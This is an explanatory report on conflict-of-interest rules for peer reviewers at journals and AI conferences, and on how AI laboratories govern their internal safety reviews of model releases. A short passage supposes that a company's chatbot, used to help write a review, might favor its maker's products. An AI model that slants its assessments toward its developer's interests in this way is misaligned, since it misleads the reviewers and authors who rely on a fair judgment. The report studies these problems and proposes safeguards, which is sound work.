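### The six reviewers under COPE's guidelines

COPE's guidelines combine fixed rules with a general duty, so applying them to the six reviewers from the earlier example shows how both work. "Declare" means the reviewer must report the tie and may review only if they can be unbiased.

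| Possible reviewer | Authors at a university | Authors at Laboratory A |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer on the model | Declare | Decline |
| Employee in another division of A | Declare | Decline |
| Employee of rival Laboratory B | Declare; decline if preparing a very similar paper | Declare; decline if preparing a very similar paper |
| Former A employee who still holds shares | Declare | Declare; decline if a close collaborator of an author in about the past 3 years |
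| Professor funded by A | Declare | Declare; decline if a recent close collaborator or grant partner of an author |
| Professor with no ties | May review, but should point out gaps in expertise | May review, but should point out gaps in expertise |

Like NIH's, the fixed tests matter most when A's own staff wrote the paper. They are stricter than NIH's in one way, because COPE makes no exception for separate parts of a large organization. When the authors work at a university, the engineer on the model and the employee from A's advertising business get the same instruction, though their stakes differ.

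The AIS rules would give the editor more guidance here. Their test of employment consequences distinguishes the engineer, whose standing at A may suffer if the paper is published, from the advertising employee, whose job would probably not be affected. Their three-year rule for shared institutions would also apply to a recent former employee of A if A's staff wrote the paper.

An editor who lets the engineer review the university's paper can separate the facts in the review from its recommendation. If the engineer recommends rejection because the team tested an old version of the model, the editor can ask the authors which version they used and when, and ignore the recommendation. This works for objections that somebody else can check, but it works badly for "our internal tests show otherwise", particularly if a nondisclosure agreement stops the engineer from describing those tests.

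### How many reviewers and editors have ties

Medicine has the best data on reviewers' finances, because US law requires drug and device companies to report their payments to physicians. In *Payments by Drug and Medical Device Manufacturers to US Peer Reviewers*, Nguyen, Murayama and colleagues (2024) started with the 2022 reviewer lists of *The BMJ*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*. They kept only the American physicians, 1,962 people out of 7,021 listed names, and looked them up in the federal payments database for 2020 to 2022.

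Of these reviewers, 58.9 percent received at least one payment. About 54 percent received general payments, such as consulting fees, speaking fees and meals, and 31.8 percent received research money. Payments totaled $1.07 billion, but about 94 percent of that was for research, and nearly all the research money went through institutions. Among those who received general payments, the median was $7,614 over the three years. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with a median of $216 for all physicians in 2018. The reviewers' figure covers three years rather than one, but even a third of it is more than ten times the physicians' median.

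The study doesn't show how many of these reviewers had a conflict, because Nguyen and colleagues didn't know whether the payments were related to the papers under review. A cardiologist who consults for a maker of heart valves has no obvious stake in a paper on asthma. The database leaves out technology companies, so nobody could use it to repeat the study for AI reviewers.

Readers rarely learn about such ties. *Conflict of interest policies for editors and peer reviewers in medical journals*, a study of 250 randomly sampled journals, found that 174 had a conflict policy for reviewers but only three published reviewers' declarations. Most of the policies covered ways of managing conflicts, and 61 percent covered enforcement. Where reviewers' statements are public, few mention a conflict. *Conflict of interest in the peer review process* reports that in a sample of 330 reviewers, 2 percent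 declared a conflict and 28 percent gave no statement either way. In a second sample of 263, the figures were 4 and 30 percent. Those reviewers may have had fewer ties than the ones Nguyen and colleagues studied, or they may have thought their ties irrelevant.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied social media research, a field closer to AI, and found recent company ties among about 30 percent of named reviewers. Their results for authors suggest that editors can't fully rely on declarations. Of the 295 papers, 49 percent had at least one author with a tie recent enough to disclose, but only 20 percent disclosed a link anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had at least one author with such a tie.

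Editors, whom the system relies on to judge other people's ties, also had ties of their own. Editors with recent industry ties handled 35 percent of the 167 papers that had an academic editor. Editors who had handled more social media papers were more likely to have a tie. Of the papers that industry-tied editors handled, 11 percent came from people who had published with the editor that year or in the previous four years. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no case of an editor without industry ties handling a co-author's paper.

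The study estimates that about 80 percent of the papers had a tie somewhere among the authors, editors and reviewers. This figure is less certain than the others because it assumes that each paper had two anonymous reviewers and that they had ties as often as the few who agreed to be named. The study also counts a tie to any of the four technology companies it covers, even if the paper didn't deal with that company's platform, so many of the ties would not be subject conflicts. But public records also miss shares, consulting and unrestricted gifts.

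The figures on individual authors are more encouraging for an editor looking for an independent reviewer. Only 21 percent of the 1,210 authors had a tie, but those with six or more papers in these journals almost always had one. An editor could therefore avoid many conflicts by asking less prominent researchers instead of inviting only the best-known names.

### Whether disclosure changes a review

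Declarations help only if somebody acts on them. John, Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether experts do, in a trial with real submissions to the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They studied authors' conflicts, not reviewers', but the trial is good evidence of how experts respond when a journal tells them about a conflict.

The journal normally keeps authors' conflict statements from reviewers. Between June 2014 and January 2018, the researchers sent the statements to about half of the reviewers. They chose at random whether each paper's first reviewer would receive them, then alternated, so that informed and uninformed reviewers judged the same papers. Reviewers didn't know the authors' names, and the editors didn't know about the trial. The trial included 838 reviewers, and the main analysis covered 888 papers.

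Reviewers scored each paper's overall desirability from 1 to 5. Informed reviewers gave an average of 2.74 and uninformed ones 2.70. For papers whose authors had declared a conflict, informed reviewers gave 2.96 and uninformed ones 2.85, so the informed reviewers were, if anything, slightly more favorable. The 95 percent confidence interval for that difference ran from −0.05 to 0.26, so any harsher response was probably very small. Editors at the journal had said earlier that a difference of 0.4 points would typically change their decision, and the trial was large enough to detect an effect of that size almost every time.

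In a follow-up survey, 78 percent of the informed group remembered seeing the disclosure statement, and reviewers generally thought they could correct for a conflict once they knew about it. Yet when John and colleagues asked 221 informed reviewers whether the statement had affected what they wrote, 81 percent answered "not at all".

The trial took place at one medical journal, and only 115 of the papers disclosed commercial funding, too few to show whether reviewers treat company money differently from a government grant. John and colleagues didn't analyze the text of the reviews or test how editors respond to conflicts. They suggest that editors, who see many more papers than reviewers do, might make better use of disclosures. That possibility matters here because the case for letting A's engineer review depends on the editor being able to discount the engineer's opinion.

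*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) relied on telling reviewers about its authors' conflicts of interest. The research institute RAND and the security company Irregular published the paper in July 2026. It uses interviews and a workshop with experts to rank ways to protect AI systems. Three of its 12 authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI laboratories, and two of the three are co-founders who hold shares in the company. A fourth author co-founded a startup that makes tools for monitoring AI agents.

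These conflicts bear directly on the results. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop, and the disclosure statement says that several recommendations could expand the market for the company's services. The experts ranked specifications for security testing second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies seventh for importance. These rankings may well be right, but a reader would want to know whether the method favored them.

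RAND sent the paper to reviewers with no financial interest in organizations that the recommendations could affect. The reviewers had to disclose their own ties and received the full disclosure statement before they started. RAND asked them whether any feature of the method could systematically favor the conflicted parties, and whether the evidence supported recommendations as strong as the paper's. The statement doesn't name the reviewers or report their answers.

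Gekker and colleagues justify the notice by referring to research showing that knowledge of authors' conflicts "sharpens their scrutiny" of methods and conclusions. They cite no study at that point, but some earlier experiments support the idea. In most of them, clinicians who read short invented abstracts found the research less credible when it came with a disclosed conflict. But those clinicians knew they were in a study, and they often read several abstracts in a row, which makes a disclosure stand out.

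The trial at the *Annals* is a much better test of the claim, and it contradicts it. Reviewers separately scored the two things that Gekker and colleagues mention. Informed reviewers gave the methods an average of 2.88, and uninformed reviewers gave them 2.80. On whether the results supported the conclusions, the averages were 2.97 and 2.88. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both were in the opposite direction from what sharper scrutiny would produce.

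RAND's procedure may still work better than the one in the trial. Its reviewers had no financial stake, and its statement explained which recommendations could benefit which company, whereas many of the disclosures at the *Annals* were vague. Most importantly, RAND used two questions to tell reviewers what to look for. John and colleagues think reviewers may ignore disclosures partly because nobody tells them whether to respond by rejecting the paper, checking the methods more closely or consulting another expert. However, nobody has tested whether RAND's questions change a review.

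John and colleagues suggest adding a methods specialist or an extra reviewer when authors have serious conflicts. A journal could adapt this for a reviewer with a subject conflict. ICMJE already encourages editors to share reviews among a paper's reviewers, so the editor could send the engineer's review to a professor with no ties to A and ask which of its objections the professor can confirm from the paper and its data.

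## AI conferences: conflicts matched by institution

A journal editor can choose reviewers one at a time and read what each declares. AI researchers publish many of their main results at conferences, where all the papers arrive by one deadline and organizers need several reviewers for each within weeks. FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, received 985 full papers for its 2026 meeting, up from 812. The main conferences in natural language processing share a reviewing system called ACL Rolling Review. Its *Declaring A Conflict Of Interest* (2022) explains that the people handling papers can't check for conflicts by hand, because they can't see the authors' names and the field is so large that they may not know of any ties between a paper's authors and its reviewers.

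Conferences therefore leave most of the checking to software, which compares the authors' institutions and contacts with the reviewers'.

### How NeurIPS builds its conflict list

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, runs its reviewing on OpenReview, a website where researchers keep a profile that many conferences use. For the 2026 conference, every author and reviewer needed an active profile by the abstract deadline. So did area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a batch of papers and recommend which to accept. Authors with out-of-date profiles risked having their papers rejected without review, and reviewers risked sanctions.

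The software looks for two kinds of conflict. A domain conflict comes from the public education and career section of the profile. If an author and a reviewer have listed the same institution in the past three years, the reviewer can't see the paper. NeurIPS asks people to list every affiliation, including sabbaticals and consulting that takes 20 percent of their time. A professor who spends one day a week at Laboratory A is therefore treated like any other employee of A and can't review a paper by A's staff.

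A personal conflict is a tie between two individuals. NeurIPS counts family and close personal relationships, ties between doctoral advisers and their students, and joint publication of original research in the past three years. The tie between adviser and student never expires. Jointly written perspective pieces don't count.

An author may have a good reason to avoid a particular reviewer, such as a bitter personal dispute, but not want to make it public. The author can record the conflict so that only the program chairs, who run the whole review, can see it. Because authors could misuse this option to avoid tough reviewers, the chairs may ask an ethics and grievances committee to look into any declaration they doubt. NeurIPS may reject an author's work without review if the author made a false declaration to influence who reviews it.

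NeurIPS also forbids reviewers to hand a paper to a student or colleague, partly because it can't check the conflicts of someone who isn't in the system. After the software assigns papers, reviewers must check the ones they receive for conflicts it missed. They aren't given the authors' names and may not search for them, so they can check little beyond the paper's subject, which isn't part of any of NeurIPS's definitions of a conflict.

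### How other conferences differ

ICML and ICLR are the other two large general conferences on machine learning. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) sets the policy for the main language-processing conferences. All of them try to keep colleagues and close collaborators from reviewing each other's papers, but their rules differ.

| Venue | Shared institution | Collaborators | Broader provisions |
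|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Past 3 years, including part-time work | Past 3 years | Hidden conflicts with individuals |
| ICML 2026 | Past 3 years; internships generally count only as personal conflicts | Past 3 years | Hidden conflicts with individuals |
| ACL | Current employer | Past 5 years | Any other circumstances that could cause bias |
| FAccT 2027 | Current colleagues | Past 2 years | Other potential conflicts, which the guide doesn't define |
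| ICLR | No period in its code of ethics | No period in its code of ethics | A duty to be open about real or perceived conflicts |

How conferences treat internships could affect many papers, because PhD students in AI often spend a summer at a company. ICML bases its definitions on the ones NeurIPS used in 2024 and asks people to enter domain conflicts "judiciously". Under that wording, a student who interned at Laboratory A records a conflict with the people they worked with, and the rest of A's staff can review the student's papers. NeurIPS still used the wording in 2025 but dropped it for 2026 and asked for all affiliations. An internship presumably counts as an affiliation, which would block everyone at A from reviewing the student's papers for three years.

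ACL counts collaborations from further back than the other conferences do, but it lists only current employers. Someone who left Laboratory A last month wouldn't have a conflict under any of ACL's specific tests when reviewing a paper by A's staff, unless they had worked with one of the authors.

Even a rule limited to current employers can seem too broad. ACL Rolling Review's guidance includes a complaint, written as if by an employee of a big technology company, about having "conflicts with 500 other people I've never met". The guidance refers such complaints to ACL's executive. ACL's policy, last updated in July 2026, has no exception like NIH's for separate parts of a large organization.

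ICLR leaves the most to the individual reviewer's judgment. Its guide for 2026 reviewers doesn't define a conflict and refers them to the 2020 code of ethics. ICLR also uses OpenReview, so it may well apply the usual automatic block on reviewing papers from one's own institution.

### The six reviewers at NeurIPS

The next table applies the NeurIPS rules to the six reviewers from the earlier example. It assumes that no university author has worked at Laboratory A and that no reviewer has a personal tie to an author.

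| Possible reviewer | Authors at a university | Authors at Laboratory A |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer on the model | Not blocked | Blocked |
| Employee in another division of A | Not blocked | Blocked |
| Employee of rival Laboratory B | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Former A employee who still holds shares | Not blocked | Blocked for 3 years after leaving |
| Professor funded by A | Not blocked | Blocked only if the professor also worked for A in the past 3 years |
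| Professor with no ties | Not blocked | Not blocked |

When the authors work at a university, the software doesn't block reviewers from Laboratory A, because no author is affiliated with it. NeurIPS could therefore send the paper to the engineer who did the safety training it criticizes.

The engineer can even ask to review the paper, because NeurIPS reviewers bid on the papers they would like to review, and the bids are an important part of the matching. Someone who works on A's model would naturally bid on a paper about it, out of interest or to protect the model. NeurIPS has rules against deceptive bidding, but they are aimed at authors and reviewers who secretly cooperate to get a paper accepted.

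If one of the university authors had spent a sabbatical at A two years ago, the software would hide the paper from all of A's staff. It wouldn't hide a paper by a team that has never worked with A, although that team may well be the most willing to publish something A dislikes. The team could perhaps use the hidden-conflict option to name one engineer it expected to be hostile, but it couldn't list everyone who works at A.

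The former employee's shares make no difference in either case, because NeurIPS's conflict definitions cover jobs and relationships but not investments. After three years, this person could review A's own papers while still holding shares in the company. At NIH, shares worth more than $10,000 would bar the same person from the review.

### Whether any conference closes the gap

Of the five policies, ACL's comes closest to covering an engineer who reviews a paper that tests their own model. It defines a conflict to include "any other circumstances that could cause a bias in evaluating the paper", which easily fits this case, and it bars anyone with a conflict from reviewing the paper or helping decide on it. ACL Rolling Review also tells reviewers who think they might have a conflict to report the paper immediately and not review it. That is stricter than COPE's guidance for journals, which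 lets the engineer declare their job and review the paper if they feel able to be unbiased.

But the clause works only if the engineer applies it. ACL Rolling Review's software can check for other circumstances only if people have already declared them in their profiles. A profile lists people and institutions rather than the subjects of papers yet to be submitted.

ICML has a weaker version of the same duty. Its *Peer-review Ethics* requires reviewers to disclose any conflict of interest, but removes them from a paper only for "close ties to the authors". The engineer should arguably tell the area chair about the job, and the area chair could then let the review go ahead.

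The gap matters most in the NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets track, which takes papers on how to test AI models, including new benchmarks and audits of existing ones. Its reviewers follow the main conference's conflict rules, and the track's extended reviewer guide (NeurIPS, 2026) adds no others. NeurIPS gives reviewers of benchmark papers a list of mandatory checks on anonymity, code and data. It could add a question about whether the reviewer's employer made any of the tested models.

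Security conferences have more experience with papers that embarrass a company, because researchers have long used them to publish attacks on commercial products. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has authors declare their conflicts when they register an abstract, according to its call for papers for 2027. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) quotes several security conferences' rules on vulnerabilities. Those rules cover when authors should warn the product's maker, but not whether the maker's staff may review the paper.

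The timing of the warning still affects the reviewer's conflict. For its 2025 meeting, the IEEE symposium considered it ethical to warn the maker 45 to 90 days before publication, and it didn't require authors to do so before submitting. An employee of the maker who reviewed the paper might therefore learn of the flaw before their company did and face the same temptation to leak it as a journal reviewer. USENIX Security, another leading conference, expected authors to report a flaw as soon as they found it unless they had strong reasons to wait, so a reviewer from the company would have less to leak.

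Warning a model's owner before publication can also undo the authors' anonymity. NeurIPS tells authors who expose a security vulnerability to follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. If a university team reports its attack to Laboratory A and then submits the paper, people at A may know who wrote it. An engineer from A who reviews the paper could recognize the attack and know which team is criticizing the model, while the team would not know who the reviewer is.

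MLSys, a conference on the computing systems behind machine learning, already has software that could keep reviewers from judging papers on their employers' models. Authors enter conflicts by hand, both for themselves and for each paper. According to MLSys' *Conflicts of Interest*, reviewers can't see a paper if they have entered one of the institutions listed for it. If the university team listed Laboratory A, the paper would be hidden from any of A's staff who had entered their employer. MLSys doesn't currently allow this, because it reserves these entries for places where an author has recently worked or studied. Authors can email the program chairs about an unusual conflict, but the chairs may ignore it.

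A conference could instead ask authors to name the maker of any system their paper evaluates, and add that company to the paper's conflict list. As with grant proposals, just using a company's model shouldn't count, since that would cover most papers on language processing. Authors might name a company just to keep its experts from reviewing their paper, but a program chair could check the claim by reading the abstract.

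Blocking A's staff from reviewing would lose what they know about the model, but ICLR's public comments could recover some of it. During the discussion period for the 2027 conference, anyone with an OpenReview account could comment on a paper, but ICLR required people outside the review to use their real names. An engineer from A could point out that the authors tested an old version of the model, and the authors could reply in public. The engineer would not score the paper, and everyone could see whom they worked for. However, A's lawyers might not let the engineer post, and nobody has to answer a request for information.

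### How often a maker's employee gets the paper

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how often the gap matters. Suppose a share p of the eligible reviewers work for Laboratory A, and the conference draws k people at random to judge a university's paper about A's model. The chance that any one of them does not work for A is 1 − p, so the chance that none of them does is about (1 − p)^k. The chance of getting at least one employee of A is therefore

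1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 5 percent of reviewers work for A and four people judge each paper, the chance that at least one of the four works for A is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. The 5 percent is hypothetical, but four is realistic, since FAccT typically gives each paper three reviewers and one area chair. If a conference received 200 university papers about A's models, about 37 would go to at least one of A's employees.

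Conferences, however, match reviewers to papers rather than drawing them at random. ICML scores each reviewer's affinity for each paper based on the reviewer's expertise, and it also lets reviewers bid on papers. People who built A's model have probably published on closely related subjects, so they should score highly for papers about it, and they are likely to bid on them.

If each of A's employees is r times as likely as any other reviewer to get the paper, A's share of the draws rises from p to rp / (rp + 1 − p). The table shows the result for p = 0.05 and four people.

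| How much likelier A's staff are to get the paper (r) | A's share of the draws | Chance of at least one A employee |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 5% | 19% |
| 3 times | 14% | 44% |
| 5 times | 21% | 61% |
| 10 times | 34% | 82% |

The values of r are also illustrative, but the chance rises quickly even when r is modest. In 2026, NeurIPS tried to give each area chair papers from a single subject area. This should make decisions more consistent, but an area chair from A who specializes in language model safety could then handle a whole batch of papers on that subject.

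Benchmark papers carry a higher risk because they often test several companies' models. If a paper covers models from three companies and each employs 5 percent of the reviewers, four randomly assigned reviewers have a 48 percent chance of including at least one from those companies. That reviewer might want their own company's model to do well. Excluding reviewers from all three companies would remove 15 percent of the pool, and probably a larger share of the best-matched reviewers.

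The number of reviewers from a laboratory is also likely to grow with the number of papers it submits. For its 2027 conference, ICLR required at least one qualified author of each paper to register to review three or more papers, and anyone with three or more submissions had to review at least six. Such rules spread the work fairly, but some of the reviewers from a company that submits many papers will review work by its competitors and critics.

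Conferences could lower the chance by choosing reviewers who know less about the subject. ACL Rolling Review considered assigning papers to the worst-matched reviewers but rejected the idea because the reviews would be bad. It thought a milder version, such as using the second-best match, might be possible. Blocking only the maker's staff would probably exclude less expertise, since other well-matched reviewers could still review the paper.

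One employee of A among three or four reviewers can't reject a paper alone. But NeurIPS tells its reviewers that area chairs rarely overrule a unanimous panel, so a single strong objection can make a likely acceptance uncertain. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers but keeps the reviewers anonymous, so a university team would have no way to find out whether the objection came from A.

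### Financial disclosure and anonymous review

Conferences have paid more attention to authors who evaluate products in which they have a financial interest. Cranor and three colleagues wrote their 2024 proposal for a working group of the Computing Research Association, which represents computing research in North America. One of the four worked at Meta. The proposal concerns authors who evaluate a product their own company sells, or who use a company's grant to evaluate its products.

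Cranor and colleagues saw two competing aims. Peer review shouldn't endorse biased papers that mainly serve a company's profits. But the public benefits when companies explain how their technology works and submit the evidence to outside review, so a ban could do harm. They described four options without picking one for every conference: forbid papers with certain financial interests, require disclosure at submission, require it in the final version, or leave disclosure to the authors.

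Disclosure at submission is the hardest to combine with anonymous review. Reviewers who read that "the authors work for the company that makes this model" can infer a good deal about who the authors are, but if they never see the statement, they can't take it into account. Cranor and colleagues noted that some conferences might accept the loss of anonymity, and that others could have someone outside the normal review examine the disclosures.

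Many conferences avoid the problem by collecting disclosures only after they accept a paper. NeurIPS requires a funding statement in the final version that covers the previous 36 months and includes donated hardware and cloud computing. Authors must also list other financial relationships that people might think influenced the paper, whatever the amount. These disclosures help readers but come too late to affect the decision to accept the paper. The conflict rules for reviewers don't require comparable disclosures, so a reviewer who received a speaking fee from Laboratory A can judge a paper about A's model without reporting the fee, although an author would have to report it.

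For 2026, ICML required authors to disclose significant conflicts when they submitted, such as "industry funding for work that evaluates or promotes the funder's product ...". Only the program chairs and an integrity chair could see the statements. If the chairs thought a conflict was relevant to the evaluation, they could pass on limited details without revealing the authors' identities. Accepted papers had to include a short public summary.

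This preserves anonymity and gives someone the information in time to use it, but it depends on a few busy people noticing which disclosures matter. Hiding the statements from reviewers may make little difference, since reviewers in the trial by John and colleagues were no harsher when they saw such statements.

Of these conferences, ICML comes closest to recognizing a subject conflict, but its example applies to authors. A university team that takes A's money to test A's model has to tell the chairs. An engineer at A who reviews an unfunded test of the same model falls under the general duty to disclose conflicts, which doesn't mention products. ICML could extend the example to reviewers by adding one sentence.

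Concern about company influence at conferences goes beyond individual reviewers. In 2022 Young and colleagues published a critique of FAccT. Aitken and colleagues cite it as an account of how "corporate capture" of the conference led to conflicts of interest in its peer review. Corporate capture here means companies using their influence to shape what researchers study and find. The charge is especially serious because FAccT is a conference on fairness and accountability, which should be a natural place to publish criticism of companies' systems.

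Capture is also hard to prove. Aitken and colleagues note that without evidence of intent, or a way to know how the research would have gone otherwise, it can look the same as collaboration that benefits both sides. A conflict check couldn't settle this because it compares one author with one reviewer at a time. If company funding leads a whole field to avoid certain questions, the papers that would have triggered a conflict never reach the conference.

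Cranor and colleagues report that FAccT required a detailed funding disclosure in the final versions of its 2023 papers. In its 2027 guide, FAccT says authors "may" add a statement of competing interests where applicable, and tells them to leave it out of the anonymous version. FAccT still defines a conflict by shared institutions and recent collaboration, so that definition alone wouldn't stop a company's employee from reviewing an audit of that company's product.

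### Reviewers who use a language model

A professor with no ties to Laboratory A might ask A's chatbot to help review a paper about A's model. If the chatbot tends to favor its maker's products, the review could be biased. OpenReview's checks wouldn't catch this, because they only compare reviewers with authors.

NeurIPS designed an experiment on AI-assisted reviewing for its 2026 conference. Reviewers who agreed to take part would get one of three conditions at random for each paper: no AI help, open-ended help from a language model inside OpenReview, or help with more structured guidance. Area chairs would then rate the reviews without knowing which condition applied. The researchers planned to log everything the reviewers typed and the model produced.

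The stated aim was to learn how reviewers work with a language model and how it affects their reviews, but the random assignment could also help show whether the model favors its maker. Researchers could compare scores from reviewers with and without the assistant on papers that criticize its maker's models, then do the same for papers that criticize other companies' models. If the assistant's help lowered scores only for papers criticizing its maker's models, that would be good evidence of bias.

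The main obstacle would be sample size, since only a small share of the papers might criticize that one company's models. Authors also had to consent before their papers could enter the experiment, and a team whose paper criticized a company's model might be less willing to let that company's assistant help judge it.

Other rules reduce the risk without measuring it. NeurIPS banned reviewers in its Evaluations and Datasets track from using language models. ICLR allowed them in 2026 but required reviewers to state on the review form how they had used them. If reviewers also had to name the model, an area chair could see when a company's product had helped write a review of research about that product.

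## In-house safety reviewers at AI laboratories and at Boeing

Journals and conferences treat reviewers who work for the model's maker as exceptions to identify. When a laboratory's employees review its new model before release, all of them have both an institutional and a subject conflict. Recusing them all would leave nobody to do the work, so the remaining safeguards concern who appoints the reviewers, what they stand to lose, and who can overrule them.

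At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employees or executives assess the model, and a board-level body oversees them. The employees know far more about the model, but their careers depend on the company. Directors may have weaker ties to the company, but they have less time and rely on what it tells them.

### Employees who assess the model

OpenAI's main reviewers form the Safety Advisory Group. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described it as "cross-functional", meaning it draws on several parts of the company. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which is still in force, sets out how the group works.

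Before a release, staff run automated tests and write a report on the model's capabilities. The group decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, such as being able to give meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon. If it has, staff write a second report on how the harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest stronger ones.

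The final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership can accept the remaining risk and can decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew, an arrangement OpenAI intends to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. A member who opposes leadership over a release and wants to stay in the group will need leadership to reappoint them within a year.

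The group's evidence also comes from employees, and OpenAI and the *Financial Times* disagree about how the company organizes them. The newspaper reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI added that the leaders for each subject report to its head of safety.

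Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives the decision on a risk report to two officeholders instead of a committee. In a risk report, a laboratory argues how dangerous its models are and how well it contains the danger. Anthropic's own experts draft the report, colleagues look for weak points, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead.

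Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each model. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than the ones it has already analyzed. Between reports, the officer's duties include approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model.

On paper, Anthropic's officer has more power than OpenAI's advisory group, because OpenAI's leadership can act without the group's approval. But the officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, and receives complaints that the company has broken it. Anthropic partly addresses this conflict by letting staff complain to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and by requiring that complaints about the officer reach at least one board member. The policy doesn't say who appoints the officer or what would prevent the company from removing an officer who blocked a release.

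Anthropic also promises to share the unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. This makes it harder for executives to hide a weak argument, because many people who understand the model can read it and object. Most of those readers probably also stand to gain financially from the release, though less than the executives do.

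Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one paragraph on governance. It mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures", but names no committee and does not explain how reviewers are chosen. Google (2026) reports elsewhere that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the governance section thin and criticized the framework for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

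### Boards and trusts that can step in

OpenAI's board-level body is the Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European rules, places the committee within the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can demand reports from leadership, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different one.

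*OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says that the committee has the final say over new models and that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, leads it. That is more power than the *Preparedness Framework* provides, since it lets the chief executive decide and the board intervene. Intervening is harder than withholding approval, because the directors have to learn of the problem and act before the release does harm. The committee's power to halt a release does have some outside backing, because it was among the terms on which Delaware's attorney general cleared OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025.

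The committee also includes a critic of the industry, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2021 and joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4 percent risk that people would catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI within the next year, and a 15 percent risk within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable, and he wanted outsiders to judge developers by verifiable behavior.

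A job that ended in 2021 is at the edge of even the longest look-back periods journals use, but a former employee may keep shares for decades. OpenAI used to state that its independent directors held no equity in the company, but neither of its current frameworks has a rule on committee members' holdings.

Anthropic's board shares oversight with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it described the trustees as financially disinterested. In most cases the chief executive and the officer approve a risk report first and inform the board and the trust afterwards. The board and the trust must both approve the report only if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models are already dangerous. This requirement is sensible because a company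 under commercial pressure could make that argument about almost any release.

The trust gained more influence in April 2026. It can now request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewers, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock market filing as showing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a co-founder. If Mowshowitz is right, an executive who decides on releases belongs to a group that can override the trustees, whom Anthropic presented as having no financial stake.

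Google's equivalent is its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Futures Council. Google says the council's members are senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, the parent company. The council complements the launch reviews, so its power over any single release is unclear.

| Body | Members | Who appoints them | Power over a release | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Staff from several parts of the company | Chief executive or a delegate | Recommends | Chief executive or a delegate |
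| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the nonprofit | Not stated in the frameworks | Reviews decisions, which the board may reverse | Not stated in the frameworks |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The two officeholders | Not stated in the policy | Decide | Board and trust, if marginal risk is central to the case |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outside trustees | Not stated in the policy | Shares approval with the board if marginal risk is central; otherwise informed | Founders together with employees, on Mowshowitz's reading |
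| Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Not stated in the framework | Not stated in the framework | Approves | Not stated in the framework |

None of the three companies' frameworks forbids in-house reviewers to own shares or says when they should step aside. The clearest conflict rules apply to outside reviewers, who can't stop a release. An organization that reviews Anthropic's risk reports may not hold a financial interest in Anthropic. Neither may the individual reviewers or anyone above them in the organization, and these people also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the company's protocols for outside assessors.

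### Whether safety staff should own shares

AI laboratories pay many employees partly in shares, and some of those holdings have become very valuable. As a result, employees and others disagree about whether people who judge a model's safety should accept shares.

Critics argue that nobody should lose a fortune by finding a model unsafe. The size of that loss depends on three things: the value of the reviewer's shares (S), the fraction by which a delayed release would lower the share price (d), and how much the reviewer's finding raises the chance of a delay (p). The expected cost of an honest warning is

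S × d × p.

Suppose a reviewer holds $5 million of the employer's shares, a delay would cut the share price by 10 percent, and a negative finding makes a delay 50 percentage points more likely. A negative finding then costs the reviewer an expected $250,000. These numbers are invented, but NIH makes a grant reviewer leave the room for holdings in the applicant that total just over $10,000. Giving a reviewer more power increases the conflict. An adviser whom the chief executive can ignore loses little by objecting, because the objection is unlikely to cause a delay, while a reviewer with a veto would lose the full $500,000.

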